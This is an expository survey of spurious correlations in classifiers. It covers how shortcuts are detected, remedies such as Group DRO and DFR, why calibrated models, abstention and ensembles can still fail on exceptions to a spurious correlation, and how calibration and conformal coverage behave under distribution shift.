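A validation set won't reveal a spurious feature if it contains the same association as the training data. Delzer and Bender trained a network to find breast cancer in microscope images from two hospitals, whose images differ in colour. In training, 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98% of the cancer images from the other. The network correctly classified 99% of the validation images, which had the same mix, but only 55.3% of test images in which hospital and diagnosis were unrelated.

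Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into features for other programs to use. They found that these features retain traces of the camera and of file compression, which people can hardly see, unlike a difference in colour. These traces can help to predict what an image shows. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

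To test whether these links make encoders sensitive to the traces, Stojnić and colleagues assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and varied the share of training images that had their class's setting. As this share rose, the network became more accurate on test images compressed by the same rule. Strong links made it less accurate on the original test images. It also became better at recognising traces that had not been part of the experiment, such as resizing and the make of the camera. A correction trained only on compression settings also reduced sensitivity to other traces.

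Even a strong association in the data does not prove that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava test this by editing the suspected cue out of a text. Their method works in four steps:

1. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label, and the method checks each association again on separate data.
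3. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and another language model checks the rewrites.
4. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls clearly after the rewrite, the method concludes that the classifier was using the pattern.

They applied it to a task in which a classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten patterns passed the statistical tests. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of a contradiction in the data by ten, but neither model relied on it. The size of each measured effect is less certain, because when a text contained several patterns, the rewrite removed them together, and part of the effect credited to one may belong to another. In a check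 of 100 accepted rewrites, six had changed the right answer.

Testing a cue this way requires someone to suspect it first. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding unsuspected associations in models that rank images by how well they match a phrase. A captioning program describes every image, and a language model lists the objects and attributes in each caption. The method then compares how often each item appears among the top-ranked images with how often it appears in the whole collection. When Parent and colleagues searched a collection of faces for "good", smiling faces were overrepresented among the top-ranked images.

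The captioning program makes mistakes, but these need not reverse the result. If it mentions an item in a share α of the images that contain it and a share β of those that don't, then on average

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference.

The sign is right whenever α is larger than β. This assumes α and β are the same for the top-ranked images as for the rest, which might not hold if, for instance, the top images are sharper. Parent and colleagues could check 15 of the associations they found in one collection of faces against another collection, and 14 had the same direction in both. The method can find only what a caption mentions, so it would miss compression traces.

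### What each remedy must know

Once engineers know the spurious feature, they can try to make the model less dependent on it. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) minimises the average penalty in the worst group instead of the average over all cases:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average penalty in g).

In practice, the method gives more weight to groups with high penalties as training goes on. It also needs strong limits on the size of the network's weights, because a large network could otherwise memorise the small groups.

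*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small data set with groups of equal size. It assumes that the network has already learned the core features but gives them too little weight. Other methods try to remove the cue. P-ClArC estimates the direction in which a network's features change when the cue is present, and gives every image's features the same value along that direction. RR-ClArC trains the network further, with a penalty if its output changes when the features move along that direction.

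*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) edits images until the classifier's prediction changes. An expert then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

Delzer and Bender compared these five methods on small data sets with strong spurious links. The table shows worst-group accuracy for two versions of the breast cancer task. In version 1, each hospital supplied 98% of one class. In version 2, 98% of the cancer images came from one hospital, but the healthy images came equally from both hospitals.

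| Method | What it needs in advance | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing | 9.2% | 42.1% |
| Group DRO | The group of every training and validation case | 53.9% | 75.6% |
| DFR | A small set with known, equal groups | 23.0% | 60.5% |
| P-ClArC | Examples with and without the cue | 62.6% | 65.3% |
| RR-ClArC | Examples with and without the cue | 68.7% | 54.9% |
| CFKD | A judge who does not rely on the cue | 45.9% | 36.2% |

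CFKD had the highest average accuracy across groups more often than any other method in the nine tests, but in version 2 it lowered accuracy for the worst group. Bender helped develop CFKD. In these tests, the expert who judged the edited images was a network trained on data without the spurious link, whereas a hospital would need a person who could judge them as reliably. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had only eight images per group, and the network had already seen them in training. The comparison was also less reliable because Delzer and Bender chose the settings for every method except CFKD using validation sets with only two images from each of the smallest groups.

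Most of these methods depend on group labels, which hospitals rarely have. Delzer and Bender tried to infer the labels by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced each answer. For four of the nine data sets, the clusters were not usable. In one of the hospital data sets, the clusters separated images with a black bar across them from the rest, instead of separating the hospitals. The clusters for version 2 were usable, but with those labels Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 38.6%, lower than with no correction.

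Text patterns gave better results. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns they had confirmed to group online comments, then retrained BERT's last layer on equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% earlier researchers got with human labels, while average accuracy fell by less than two points. On the sentence task, retraining only the last layer did not help. Erasing the cue from BERT's features lowered ordinary accuracy on that task by about 15 points, probably because the same features also carried information the task needed.

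Group labels protect only the groups that someone has defined. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that there is always some group whose omission makes Group DRO unreliable. Without it, either ordinary training already meets Group DRO's goal, or some model that meets the goal does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training would. Partial knowledge of the groups can still help. On a set of online comments, they revealed only one demographic group at a time when choosing settings, and Group DRO still raised worst-group accuracy over all groups from 48.0% to between 62.9% and 66.7%.

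Their method, MARLA, uses the first model's errors instead of group labels. It runs the model on labelled cases kept out of training and gives more weight to those where the model assigned the true label a low probability. It then finds the few directions in which the features of the weighted cases vary most, and learns a correction to the logits only along those directions. Without any group labels, worst-group accuracy rose from 69.1% to 90.1% on Waterbirds. On CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays, it rose from 41.7% to 75.3%, but average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6%.

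MARLA cannot add a core feature that the network never learned, or correct a failure that is missing from the held-out cases. Errors can also fail to identify the groups that need help, for example when the labels are wrong. An older method, Just Train Twice, trains a second model with extra weight on the cases that the first model got wrong. It reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.3% to 67.2% on records of heart patients, again without group labels.

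### Spurious for which use?

Whether a feature is spurious depends on what it is used for. Stojnić and colleagues found that networks trained on images whose compression was strongly linked to their class were better at telling generated images from real photographs. For that task, traces of cameras and compression are legitimate evidence. Similarly, the direction of an X-ray is a poor basis for diagnosing effusion at a hospital with different imaging practices, but it is useful for deciding which of the current classifier's answers to check.

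Delzer and Bender call the features that a model should use "causal", but a causal link with the disease isn't enough to make a feature a good one. Pneumonia causes the shadow in the lung, and severe pneumonia can also cause a hospital to take the X-ray from front to back. The shadow is the better feature because its link with the disease comes from the body and should hold at any hospital, while the link between the disease and the X-ray's direction depends on staff and equipment.

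The intended use also determines whether a remedy is worth the loss in accuracy. In the two-feature example, the shadow has an accuracy of 0.8, and the marker's accuracy is the share of a hospital's cases in which it agrees with the label. The marker therefore gives the better average wherever that share is above 0.8. At the original hospitals, where it is 0.95, removing the marker would lower accuracy by 15 percentage points. But at any hospital, the marker is wrong on every pneumonia patient whose X-ray lacks it. A hospital that promises a minimum accuracy for every group could not rely on the marker even where it gives the better average.

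## Why can a calibrated model still fail on a spurious correlation?

Calibration compares confidence with average accuracy across all cases given the same confidence. A model can therefore be perfectly calibrated while giving the same confidence to a large group of cases it gets right and a small group it gets wrong. Spurious correlations tend to create such groups.

### A classifier that uses only the background

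In the Waterbirds task, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Suppose half of 1,000 test photos show waterbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the photos for each kind of bird. A classifier that uses only the background answers "waterbird" when it detects water and "landbird" when it detects land. If its training photos had the same mix, the usual training loss leads it to give every answer a confidence of 0.95.

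| Photographs | Number | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird | 950 | 0.95 | 100% |
| Background does not match | 50 | 0.95 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.95 | 95% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 because confidence and accuracy are both 0.95. But the classifier is wrong on every exception to the spurious correlation, and its confidence there is still 0.95.

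Adjusting the confidence can't fix this. Temperature scaling would leave it at 0.95, which is already the best single value, and any other formula that uses only the confidence would give the exceptions the same value as the other cases. Selective prediction doesn't help either, because the system answers every case if the threshold is 0.95 or lower and none if it is higher.

Split conformal prediction has the same weakness. If the score is 1 minus the probability of the true label, it is 0.05 for the matching photographs and 0.95 for the exceptions. With a target coverage of 90%, the threshold is 0.05, so each prediction set contains only the label that matches the background. These sets cover 95% of all cases and 0% of the exceptions. With a target of 99%, the threshold rises to 0.95, and the sets are useless because every one contains both labels.

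A user who cares only about average results, and whose photographs keep the same mix, can rely on the model's 0.95 confidence, which is the correct probability given only the background. But in medicine, the exceptions to the correlation may be the patients who most need a diagnosis, such as those with a collapsed lung who don't yet have a chest drain. And if the mix changes in use so that the background matches the bird in only 50% of photographs, accuracy falls to 50% while confidence stays at 0.95, so the calibration error becomes 0.45.

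Real networks can come close to this example. Delzer and Bender's networks did when the cue was simple, such as a background's brightness or a watermark.

### Why an ensemble may not disagree

Suppose all five members of an ensemble have learned to use the background. Each gives a photograph of a duck on grass a 0.95 probability of showing a landbird, so the average is also 0.95. The total entropy and each member's entropy are both 0.29 bits, so the disagreement is 0. The entropy split therefore classifies all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even though a model that used the bird's shape could remove much of it.

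Giving each ensemble member different random starting weights may not prevent this. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) analyzes a small network trained on artificial data in which either of two features is enough to determine the label. The simple feature is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, so one cut-off separates the classes. The complex feature is 0 for one class and either +1 or −1 for the other, so it takes two cut-offs. The paper proves that, for nearly all random starting weights, the network relies on the simple feature after a short period of training and gives the complex one almost no weight. Nearly all members of an ensemble would therefore ignore the complex feature.

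The paper also tested three larger network designs on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. All three relied only on the digit, although the photograph also predicted the label almost perfectly. Mixing these designs in one ensemble would therefore not have made its members use different features.

### What happens when real models abstain

Most real networks use both the core feature and the spurious one, so their confidence varies and a threshold has some effect. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested that effect on five data sets with known spurious correlations. They trained standard networks, raised the confidence threshold step by step, and measured each group's accuracy on the cases the model still answered.

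| Data set | What the model predicts | Spurious attribute | Worst-group accuracy as the answer rate falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lungs | Support device, such as a chest drain | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
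| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Abstention raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but on CelebA, the more confident the model was about a photograph in the worst group, the more likely it was to be wrong. That group was usually blond men, who appeared in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have concluded that abstention was working.

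On MultiNLI, abstention raised accuracy in every group, but not equally. When the model answered only half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the *margin*, which is the model's confidence (on a scale where 0 means a probability of 0.5) with a plus sign for a right answer and a minus sign for a wrong one. With a threshold of τ, the system answers only cases with a margin of at least τ or at most −τ. If F(m) is the share of a group's cases with a margin below m, the accuracy on answered cases is

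A(τ) = [1 − F(τ)] / [F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)].

Raising the confidence threshold τ removes predictions with margins between −τ and τ, leaving confident correct answers and confident errors. Suppose one group's margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Its accuracy is 84% when the model answers everything and 96% at τ = 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. If the worst group's margins have the same spread but a mean of −0.5, its accuracy falls from 31% to 18%, because most of the remaining predictions are confident errors. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, each increase in the threshold improves a group's accuracy if it starts at 50% or above and reduces it otherwise.

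This fits CelebA, where worst-group accuracy started below 50%. It doesn't fully explain Waterbirds or CheXpert-device, where worst-group accuracy started above 50% but the worst groups had lopsided margin distributions, with a long tail of confident errors.

To check whether abstention favoured some groups, Jones and colleagues compared each model with a reference that gave the same total numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold but selected them without regard to group. The models did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group. The reference is hard to match. If the worst group has an error rate of 35% and the other groups 5%, a model can match it at every threshold only if borderline cases, with margins near zero, are at least seven times as common in the worst group. Measuring confidence with Monte Carlo dropout instead gave a similar pattern and slightly worse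 results.

### Group-robust training and newer models

Jones and colleagues then trained the networks with Group DRO. This made the groups much more similar in their margin distributions and in their accuracy before any abstention. As the models answered fewer cases, worst-group accuracy now rose on all five data sets at about the same rate as the reference, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

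MultiNLI was an odd exception, as accuracy dropped in two groups at very low answer rates. Jones and colleagues read the 20 most confident examples from these groups and found that 17 were mislabeled, so the model was probably right on many of its apparent errors.

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, repeated the comparison on two versions of CLIP and on SigLIP, which classify images by matching them with text. On Waterbirds, they set the threshold to answer about 80% of cases and used the difference between the two highest logits as the confidence score. With two classes, this ranks cases in the same order as the softmax probability. The answer rate in the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. For OpenAI's CLIP, the error rate in the worst group was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% for the reference that ignores groups. Changing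 the background behind the same bird also changed the score, which is direct evidence that the confidence depended on the background.

The result did not fully carry over to NICO++, a collection of photographs in 60 categories and six common settings, where the error rate in the worst setting was not clearly above the reference. Spurious correlations don't always make abstention unfair to the worst group, so engineers need to measure the effect for each model and data set.

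Choosing a different confidence score did not solve the problem either. Using the highest logit alone reduced the gap in answer rates on Waterbirds to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On NICO++, it raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. Sahoo and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the original score, which makes abstention more even but less accurate. For OpenAI's CLIP on NICO++, at least one noise level matched or beat the highest logit on both the gap and the overall error rate.

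### Do better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts?

Bihani and Rayz (2024) trained five language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight text classification tasks. In *The Reliability Paradox*, they report that the better-calibrated models relied more on shortcuts, meaning superficial cues. If so, a low ECE would be a warning sign that a model relies on shortcuts.

Their evidence for this claim is weak. They single out BERT and RoBERTa as better calibrated and more dependent on shortcuts, and DeBERTa and BART as the reverse. But averaged over the eight tasks, RoBERTa used shortcuts in 80% of its predictions and DeBERTa in 83%. Within tasks, their results show no consistent pattern. A lower ECE tended to accompany more shortcut use in three tasks and less in four, and in the eighth all five models had an ECE of 0.01. Five models per task are also too few to establish a trend.

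Part of the case rests on a ratio that divides a model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by its share of shortcut predictions. Bihani and Rayz treat a low ratio as a sign that a model depends on shortcuts, but poor accuracy also lowers it. In irony detection, BERT used shortcuts less often than the other four models but still had the second-lowest ratio, because its F1 score was only about 0.39.

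The way Bihani and Rayz counted shortcuts is a further problem. For each prediction, they found the three words that most influenced the model and checked whether these were among the 5% of words most strongly associated with the predicted label. This method counts "awesome" as a shortcut when it appears in a positive review, although it is good evidence that the review is positive. When models classified news articles by topic, 92% to 97% of their predictions counted as shortcuts. Bihani and Rayz accept that words such as "President" can be genuine cues to a topic, so these percentages don't measure how often a model used the wrong feature.

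Some of the ECE values are also hard to believe. On SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, every model had an ECE between 0.44 and 0.47 despite an F1 score of at least 0.90. Overconfidence can't explain this, because a model that is right 95% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 5 percentage points. The models' confidence could have been barely above 0.5 on nearly every review, but that would be unusual after such training.

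A mistake in the calculation may be a better explanation. If the calculation used the probability of "positive" as the confidence for every answer, a correct "negative" answer would get a confidence near 0. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be about 0.95 on half of the reviews, giving an ECE of about 0.47.

The weaker claim, that a low ECE doesn't rule out shortcuts, is still true. The background classifier proves it without any experiment.

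### Calibration within many groups

One reply is to require calibration within groups as well as overall. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call this *multicalibration*. An engineer starts with a list of groups, which may overlap. For every group S and every predicted probability v, the condition is

|v − average true probability among the cases in S with prediction v| ≤ α,

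where α is a small permitted error. The method looks for a group and a prediction level that break the condition, corrects those predictions, and repeats until none are left. It can start from any existing model without increasing the average squared error, and it needs enough labelled cases from each group.

The groups must be identifiable from the input. This excludes "photographs whose background does not match the bird", because identifying them requires knowing the label. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this limit with a forecast made a year ahead that gives a city an 80% chance of rain each day. It rains on 8 days out of 10, and the mayor complains that the forecast was too pessimistic about the 2 sunny days, but nobody could have identified those days in advance.

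But a photograph contains more evidence than its background. Suppose a program detects a broad bill in 80% of waterbirds and 20% of landbirds, whatever the background. Among photographs with land behind the bird, multicalibration would lower the probability of "landbird" from 0.95 to 0.83 where the program detects a broad bill, and raise it to 0.99 where it doesn't. With water behind the bird, the probability of "waterbird" would rise to 0.99 where the program detects a broad bill and fall to 0.83 where it doesn't. With a review threshold of 0.95, the system would now send 23% of cases to a person, including 80% of the exceptions. The improvement comes from the bill detector, so somebody must first find a feature that helps identify the bird.

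The corrected probabilities still depend on the mix of photographs. If the background matched the bird only half the time, the correct probability of "landbird" for a broad-billed bird on land would be 0.20, not 0.83.

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by requiring a model to be calibrated in each of several environments, such as different hospitals. If 85% of patients with a predicted risk of 0.9 are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the model may be using an association that differs between the hospitals. The background classifier would fail this test if engineers tried it on two collections of photographs with different match rates.

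Wald and colleagues prove that if a linear classifier's features follow bell curves, calibration in enough environments ensures that it gives spurious features no weight. There must be more than twice as many environments as spurious features, so ten such features would require at least 21 hospitals. The hospitals must also differ in sufficiently varied ways. On four real-world data sets, training or adjusting models for calibration across environments improved their performance in new ones, so the approach can help even outside the conditions of the proof.

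The proof assumes that the environment has no direct effect on the label, which may be false when prevalence differs between hospitals. By recognising the hospital, for example, the pneumonia classifier could be calibrated at both Mount Sinai and the NIH, yet still give some Indiana patients far too high a probability of pneumonia.

### Coverage for every group

Conformal prediction can also guarantee coverage within each group if the engineer calculates a separate threshold for each one. When a group depends on the label, the system tests each possible label against the threshold of the group the case would belong to if that label were true, so it must be given the background but not the type of bird.

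For the background classifier, this gives a threshold of 0.05 for the two matching groups and 0.95 for the two groups of exceptions. For a bird on land, "landbird" scores 0.05 and "waterbird" scores 0.95, and both meet their thresholds. The same happens on water, so every set contains both labels. The guarantee holds for every group, but the sets don't help identify the bird.

Real models give more useful sets. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, trained classifiers on features from several existing networks. With CLIP features, ordinary training and a target of 90%, a single threshold covered 89% of all Waterbirds test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. That group barely affected overall coverage because it made up only about 2.5% of the images. Separate thresholds raised coverage in the worst group to 85%. The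 average set for that group grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28, and the average over all images grew from 0.98 to 1.21 (some sets were empty).

The title overstates the advantage over training. In the same setting, retraining the last layer on equal-sized groups gave 85% coverage in the worst group with a single threshold. The experiments do show that separate thresholds worked regardless of the training method. Across methods, worst-group coverage varied by up to 36 percentage points with a single threshold, but by no more than 2.4 points with separate ones.

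Separate thresholds also worked when Octadion and colleagues reduced the match between label and attribute from 95% to 50%. This changes the size of each group but not the images within it, so coverage within each group should stay the same. The experiment didn't test changes to the images themselves, which a new camera or kind of background could cause. If nobody has recorded the backgrounds, a second model can predict them. For two of the three scores tested, worst-group coverage using predicted groups was within 2 points of coverage using true groups in 30 of 34 comparisons.

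The simplest version of group-wise coverage requires groups that don't overlap. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends it to overlapping groups defined by the input, and *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends it to overlapping groups that also depend on the label. But *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that no method can guarantee coverage for every possible input without further assumptions, so somebody has to choose the groups. That choice can go out of date. Gourabathina and colleagues point out that the medically relevant groups of patients changed during the COVID-19 pandemic with new variants, vaccination and treatments.

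For systems that abstain, engineers can limit the error rate in each group instead. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) does this for multiple-choice questions with a limit of 10%. The system then abstains more often for groups on which the model makes more errors, which protects users in those groups from wrong answers but may leave them with few answers.

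### Ensembles trained to differ

Engineers can also train the members of an ensemble to use different features. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, present a method called DivDis that works as follows:

1. Train one network with two or more output layers, called heads, and penalise each head for errors on the labelled training data.
2. Run the heads on unlabelled cases from the new conditions, and add a penalty when one head's answers help to predict another's.
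3. Find the cases on which the heads disagree most, and ask a person to label a few of them.
4. Keep the head that is right most often on those cases.

The penalty in step 2 encourages independence rather than simple disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite answer would still be using the same feature. If one head learns the background and the other learns the bird, they will disagree about a duck on grass. If they give "landbird" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the average is 0.5 and the disagreement is 0.71 bits, compared with 0 for the ordinary ensemble. DivDis uses this disagreement to choose a head, but a system could also abstain because of it.

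In tasks where the spurious feature matched the label in every training case, DivDis did better with 4 labelled cases from the new conditions than two other methods did with 128. But it needs unlabelled cases in which the features conflict, and it can't produce different heads if only one rule fits the training data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that the accuracy of such methods could drop by up to 30 percentage points when the mix of unlabelled cases didn't suit the method. Making the members different also doesn't guarantee that any of them learns the core feature.

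In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), penalties for similarity produced better ensembles of large image classifiers than random starting weights alone, but they did not appear to help language models.

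## What happens to uncertainty estimates when conditions change?

Every method described so far estimates uncertainty from past data. When conditions change, the estimate can become wrong along with the prediction. Whether anyone can notice this from the inputs depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of change

The table shows three changes that a pneumonia classifier might meet.

| Change | Example | What can reveal it |
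|---|---|---|
| New kinds of input | X-rays of children, after training on adults | A score for a single image, if the network's features differ |
| A new mix of familiar cases | Pneumonia falls from 34% of patients to 1% | Statistics over many images |
| A changed relation between input and label | The same hazy patch now means pneumonia less often | Outcome labels |

In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but p(y|x), the probability of each label for a given input, stays the same. In *label shift*, some labels become more or less common, but the inputs for each label look the same as before. In *concept shift*, p(y|x) changes. Moving a model to another hospital can involve all three.

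A change in the mix of patients can't be detected from a single image, because each image is of a familiar kind, but it can be detected from a large batch. Suppose the classifier flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. It will flag about 34% of all patients where 34% have pneumonia, but only 10.7% where 1% do. An engineer who sees 10.7% flagged can calculate the new prevalence as (10.7% − 10%)/(80% − 10%) = 1% and correct the probabilities. This works only if the 80% and 10% rates still hold at the new hospital, and they may not if its images look different.

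The relation between images and diagnoses can change without any visible change in the images, even in a large batch. Suppose 100 of a hospital's X-rays each month show a hazy patch, and 70 of those patients have pneumonia. In spring, pneumonia becomes rarer and heart failure more common, so there are still 100 such X-rays but only 40 of the patients have pneumonia. The images look the same as before, so any score computed from them stays the same, whether it comes from softmax, an ensemble or a distance to the training data. The classifier will keep giving a probability of 0.7 when the correct figure is 0.4. Confirmed diagnoses would reveal the problem quickly. Among 20 patients with a patch, about 8 would now have pneumonia, and if the rate were still 70%, the chance of finding 8 or fewer would be about 0.5%.

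### The first large test

By 2019, researchers knew that temperature scaling worked well when test data resembled the training data, but nobody had compared many methods on a large scale when the two differed. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) did this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on copies with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, each at five strengths. They also used text, DNA sequences and 37 million records of online advertisements, in which they simulated change by replacing categories at random.

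The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) across the altered versions of three data sets. A quarter of the versions had errors above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Advertisements, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
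| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |

On photographs, every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption grew stronger. Temperature scaling helped, but the ensemble performed much better under strong corruption. Temperature scaling still uses the temperature fitted to clean images, whereas the ensemble's members may make different predictions for a blurred image. Networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium or strong corruption, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from its size. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

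The results on advertisements were less favourable. Temperature scaling made calibration worse, and the ensemble's median ECE was slightly higher than a single network's. The ensemble had a better median Brier score, 0.366 against 0.385, but that score depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

### What has changed with newer models

Newer image networks don't always become overconfident when conditions change. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older networks with three newer ones that had extensive pre-training. The newer ones were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt, for example, classified 86.2% of them correctly but had an ECE of 0.094. On new photographs collected by the same procedure, the newer networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

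Part of this improvement comes from two errors cancelling. A shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, so a model that starts underconfident moves towards calibration. Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence, and the shift can then make the model overconfident. For EVA, another of the newer networks, scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two strongest levels of corruption. Some of the improvement seems real, because confidence rose less relative to accuracy in the newer networks than in the older ones.

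The advantage did not carry over to medical images. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on images of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, calibration error again rose with classification error. They suggest that the robustness on ImageNet came from pre-training on huge numbers of similar photographs, not from the networks' design.

Results are more encouraging for real changes in medical images and photographs. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers for *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* Their eight tasks included moves to new scanners, hospitals and countries. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pre-trained on broad data) were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, both on familiar data and under shift. Combining three classifiers in an ensemble improved calibration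 further.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that the best way to improve a single classifier's calibration under shift was to add photographs of textures to the calibration data, about one for every ten real calibration images. This helped even on medical tasks, even though the textures were unrelated to them. The textures probably make the fitted correction more cautious in general, which would also explain why calibration on familiar images often got worse. In ensembles, adding textures often worsened calibration under shift too. Ensembles were better calibrated under shift when each member's temperature was fitted separately before averaging. On familiar images, it was usually better to average first and then fit one temperature.

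Pre-training does not prevent severe failures. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. Fifteen of the encoders were pre-trained, eight of them on images of the Earth. The researchers kept the encoders fixed and trained only a final layer for each task. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest. Complete cloud cover hides the ground, so low accuracy is unavoidable, but a good estimator would give low confidence. Instead, ECE under the heaviest cloud ranged from 0.32 to 0.82.

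The encoders pre-trained on images of the Earth were as well calibrated as the general ones on clear images, but more overconfident under every type and strength of corruption. Temperature scaling, fitted on clear images, barely changed their average expected calibration error (ECE) under moderate cloud, which was 0.403 with scaling and 0.400 without. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Ensembles helped only partly, but this was a weak test because their members shared an encoder and differed only in the final layer.

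Abstention also failed under severe corruption, where dropping the 10% of images with the lowest confidence barely improved accuracy. An engineer could not have picked the right encoder in advance, because the encoders' calibration ranking on clear images had almost no relation to their ranking under moderate cloud.

Changing how a model is trained may work better than correcting its uncertainty estimates afterwards. The training method in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than most alternatives on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images at every level of corruption. Evidence since 2019 still supports using ensembles of whole networks, and now also supports pre-training on data similar to the task. It does not support relying on a correction fitted only to familiar data.

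### Why conformal coverage fails

Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage because a new case's score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. If the new cases are harder, high ranks become more likely and the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a hospital's predictions of length of stay have errors that follow a bell curve, and an interval of plus or minus 4 days covers 90% of patients. If errors at a second hospital are one and a half times as large, the same interval covers only about 73%. If they are smaller instead, coverage rises above 90% and the intervals are wider than necessary.

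Good average coverage under shift can hide such failures. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2025) calibrated prediction sets for vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on one data set and tested them on another. The target coverage was 90% and the average was 92.8%, but two of the 30 pairings reached only 83%. The average was high partly because many sets were larger than necessary. Even when the data set stayed the same, coverage ranged from 87% to 99%.

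### Reweighting the calibration cases

If engineers know how the inputs have changed, they can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. The weight of an input x is

w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

where p(x) is how common such inputs are in the calibration data and q(x) is how common they are in the new conditions. The threshold is then the score at which the accumulated weight, counting from the smallest score, reaches 90% of the total. The total includes the new case's own weight, which counts as if its score were infinite.

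In the earlier example, coverage is 94% for adults and 54% for children, which averages 90% when a tenth of the cases are children. At a hospital where half the patients are children, the same interval would cover only 74%. Reweighting makes each child count nine times as much as an adult, which widens the interval until average coverage at the new hospital is 90%. It also makes the threshold less stable, because a weighted sample of 90 adults and 9 children is only about as informative as 36 equally weighted cases.

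The method can also show that the data are inadequate. If only one of the 99 calibration cases were a child, a new child's own weight would be a third of the total. The calibration cases would together have only two-thirds of the weight, so no finite score could reach the required 90%, and the interval would include every possible length of stay.

The guarantee holds only if the weights are correct and the relation between input and label hasn't changed. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) stress in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that engineers must know the ratio q(x)/p(x) or approximate it well, which is hard for inputs as complex as images. If only the relation changes, every weight is 1 and reweighting has no effect. Even with perfect weights, the 90% coverage is only an average.

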